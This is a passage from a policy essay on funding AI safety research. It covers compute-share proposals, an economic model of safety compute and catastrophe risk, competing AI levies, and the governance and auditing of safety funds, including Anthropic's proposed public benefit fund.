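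No frontier developer has publicly adopted the one-third share. OpenAI's disputed promise of 20% of its computing power came closest, but it predates these proposals. According to Fortune (2025), Bengio was still complaining that competition pushed the leading companies to focus on capability and invest too little in safety research.

More recent proposals concern computing power instead of money. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposed minimum shares of computing power for customers and for transparent safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to examine where the safety share should come from. In the model, taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from capability research delays them. The delay gives safety researchers more time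 but makes customers wait longer for better models.

In Gan's main example, moving computing power from customers to safety work cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These figures depend on how much safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. They also assume that safety work is concentrated early, whereas a constant share of a growing stock of chips provides most of its computing power late. Gan finds that committing to a constant share before anyone knows which safety methods will work has little downside, unless the safety work also speeds up capabilities. This weakens one excuse for waiting but doesn't help decide what counts as safety work.

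Politicians and AI executives have mostly proposed levies for purposes other than safety research. The House bill would pay for jobs, housing and care. In July 2026 Dario Amodei suggested taxing AI companies to fund a basic income (Hogg, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*). Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, wants a levy on revenue to support European culture (ITPro, *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*). If a government taxes AI companies, safety research will have to compete with causes that many more voters support.

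### Who chooses the grants and checks the accounts

Dependable payments are of limited use if the payers can steer the money towards topics that don't threaten their interests. Voluntary donors can do this without breaking any rule, because the fund's managers know which donors might stop giving. A levy weakens the threat of withdrawal, but its payers could still gain influence through seats on the board.

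The people who choose grants should therefore not work for a contributor or own shares in one. Excluding company staff altogether would waste their knowledge of which tests they could use, so they could instead submit written comments, which the fund would publish with its decisions. A separate panel should review the finished work, as at the carmakers' institute, so that nobody judges a project they chose.

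Grant contracts should give researchers the right to publish whatever they find. Contributors could see a draft 60 days before publication to repair a security flaw or correct a mistake, but they should not be able to extend the delay. Some results, such as the AI Safety Fund's prompts on the misuse of bacteria, would be dangerous to publish in full. Reviewers without ties to the contributors should decide what to withhold, and the fund should disclose when they have withheld something.

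An outside auditor should check the fund's accounts every year, and the published accounts should list what each contributor owed, what it paid and when. Without that list, nobody can embarrass a company that pays late. Computing credits should be in a separate column that shows both their list price and what they cost the donor. If the fund relies on a levy on revenue, the auditor would also have to check how each company calculated its AI revenue.

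Anthropic's plans for a much larger fund leave most of these questions open. In October 2026 the company said it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund if shareholders approve. Anthropic was worth close to $1 trillion earlier in the year, so the stake could be worth about $50 billion. The fund could receive another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline it has not yet announced, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026).

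The board can decide not to make the extra contributions, even though they appear to follow a formula. Anthropic would also wholly own the fund, and its example of a cause is the labour market, not safety research. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that the company has not settled who will choose the recipients or how open the fund will be, though it has promised details of the fund's governance in the coming months.
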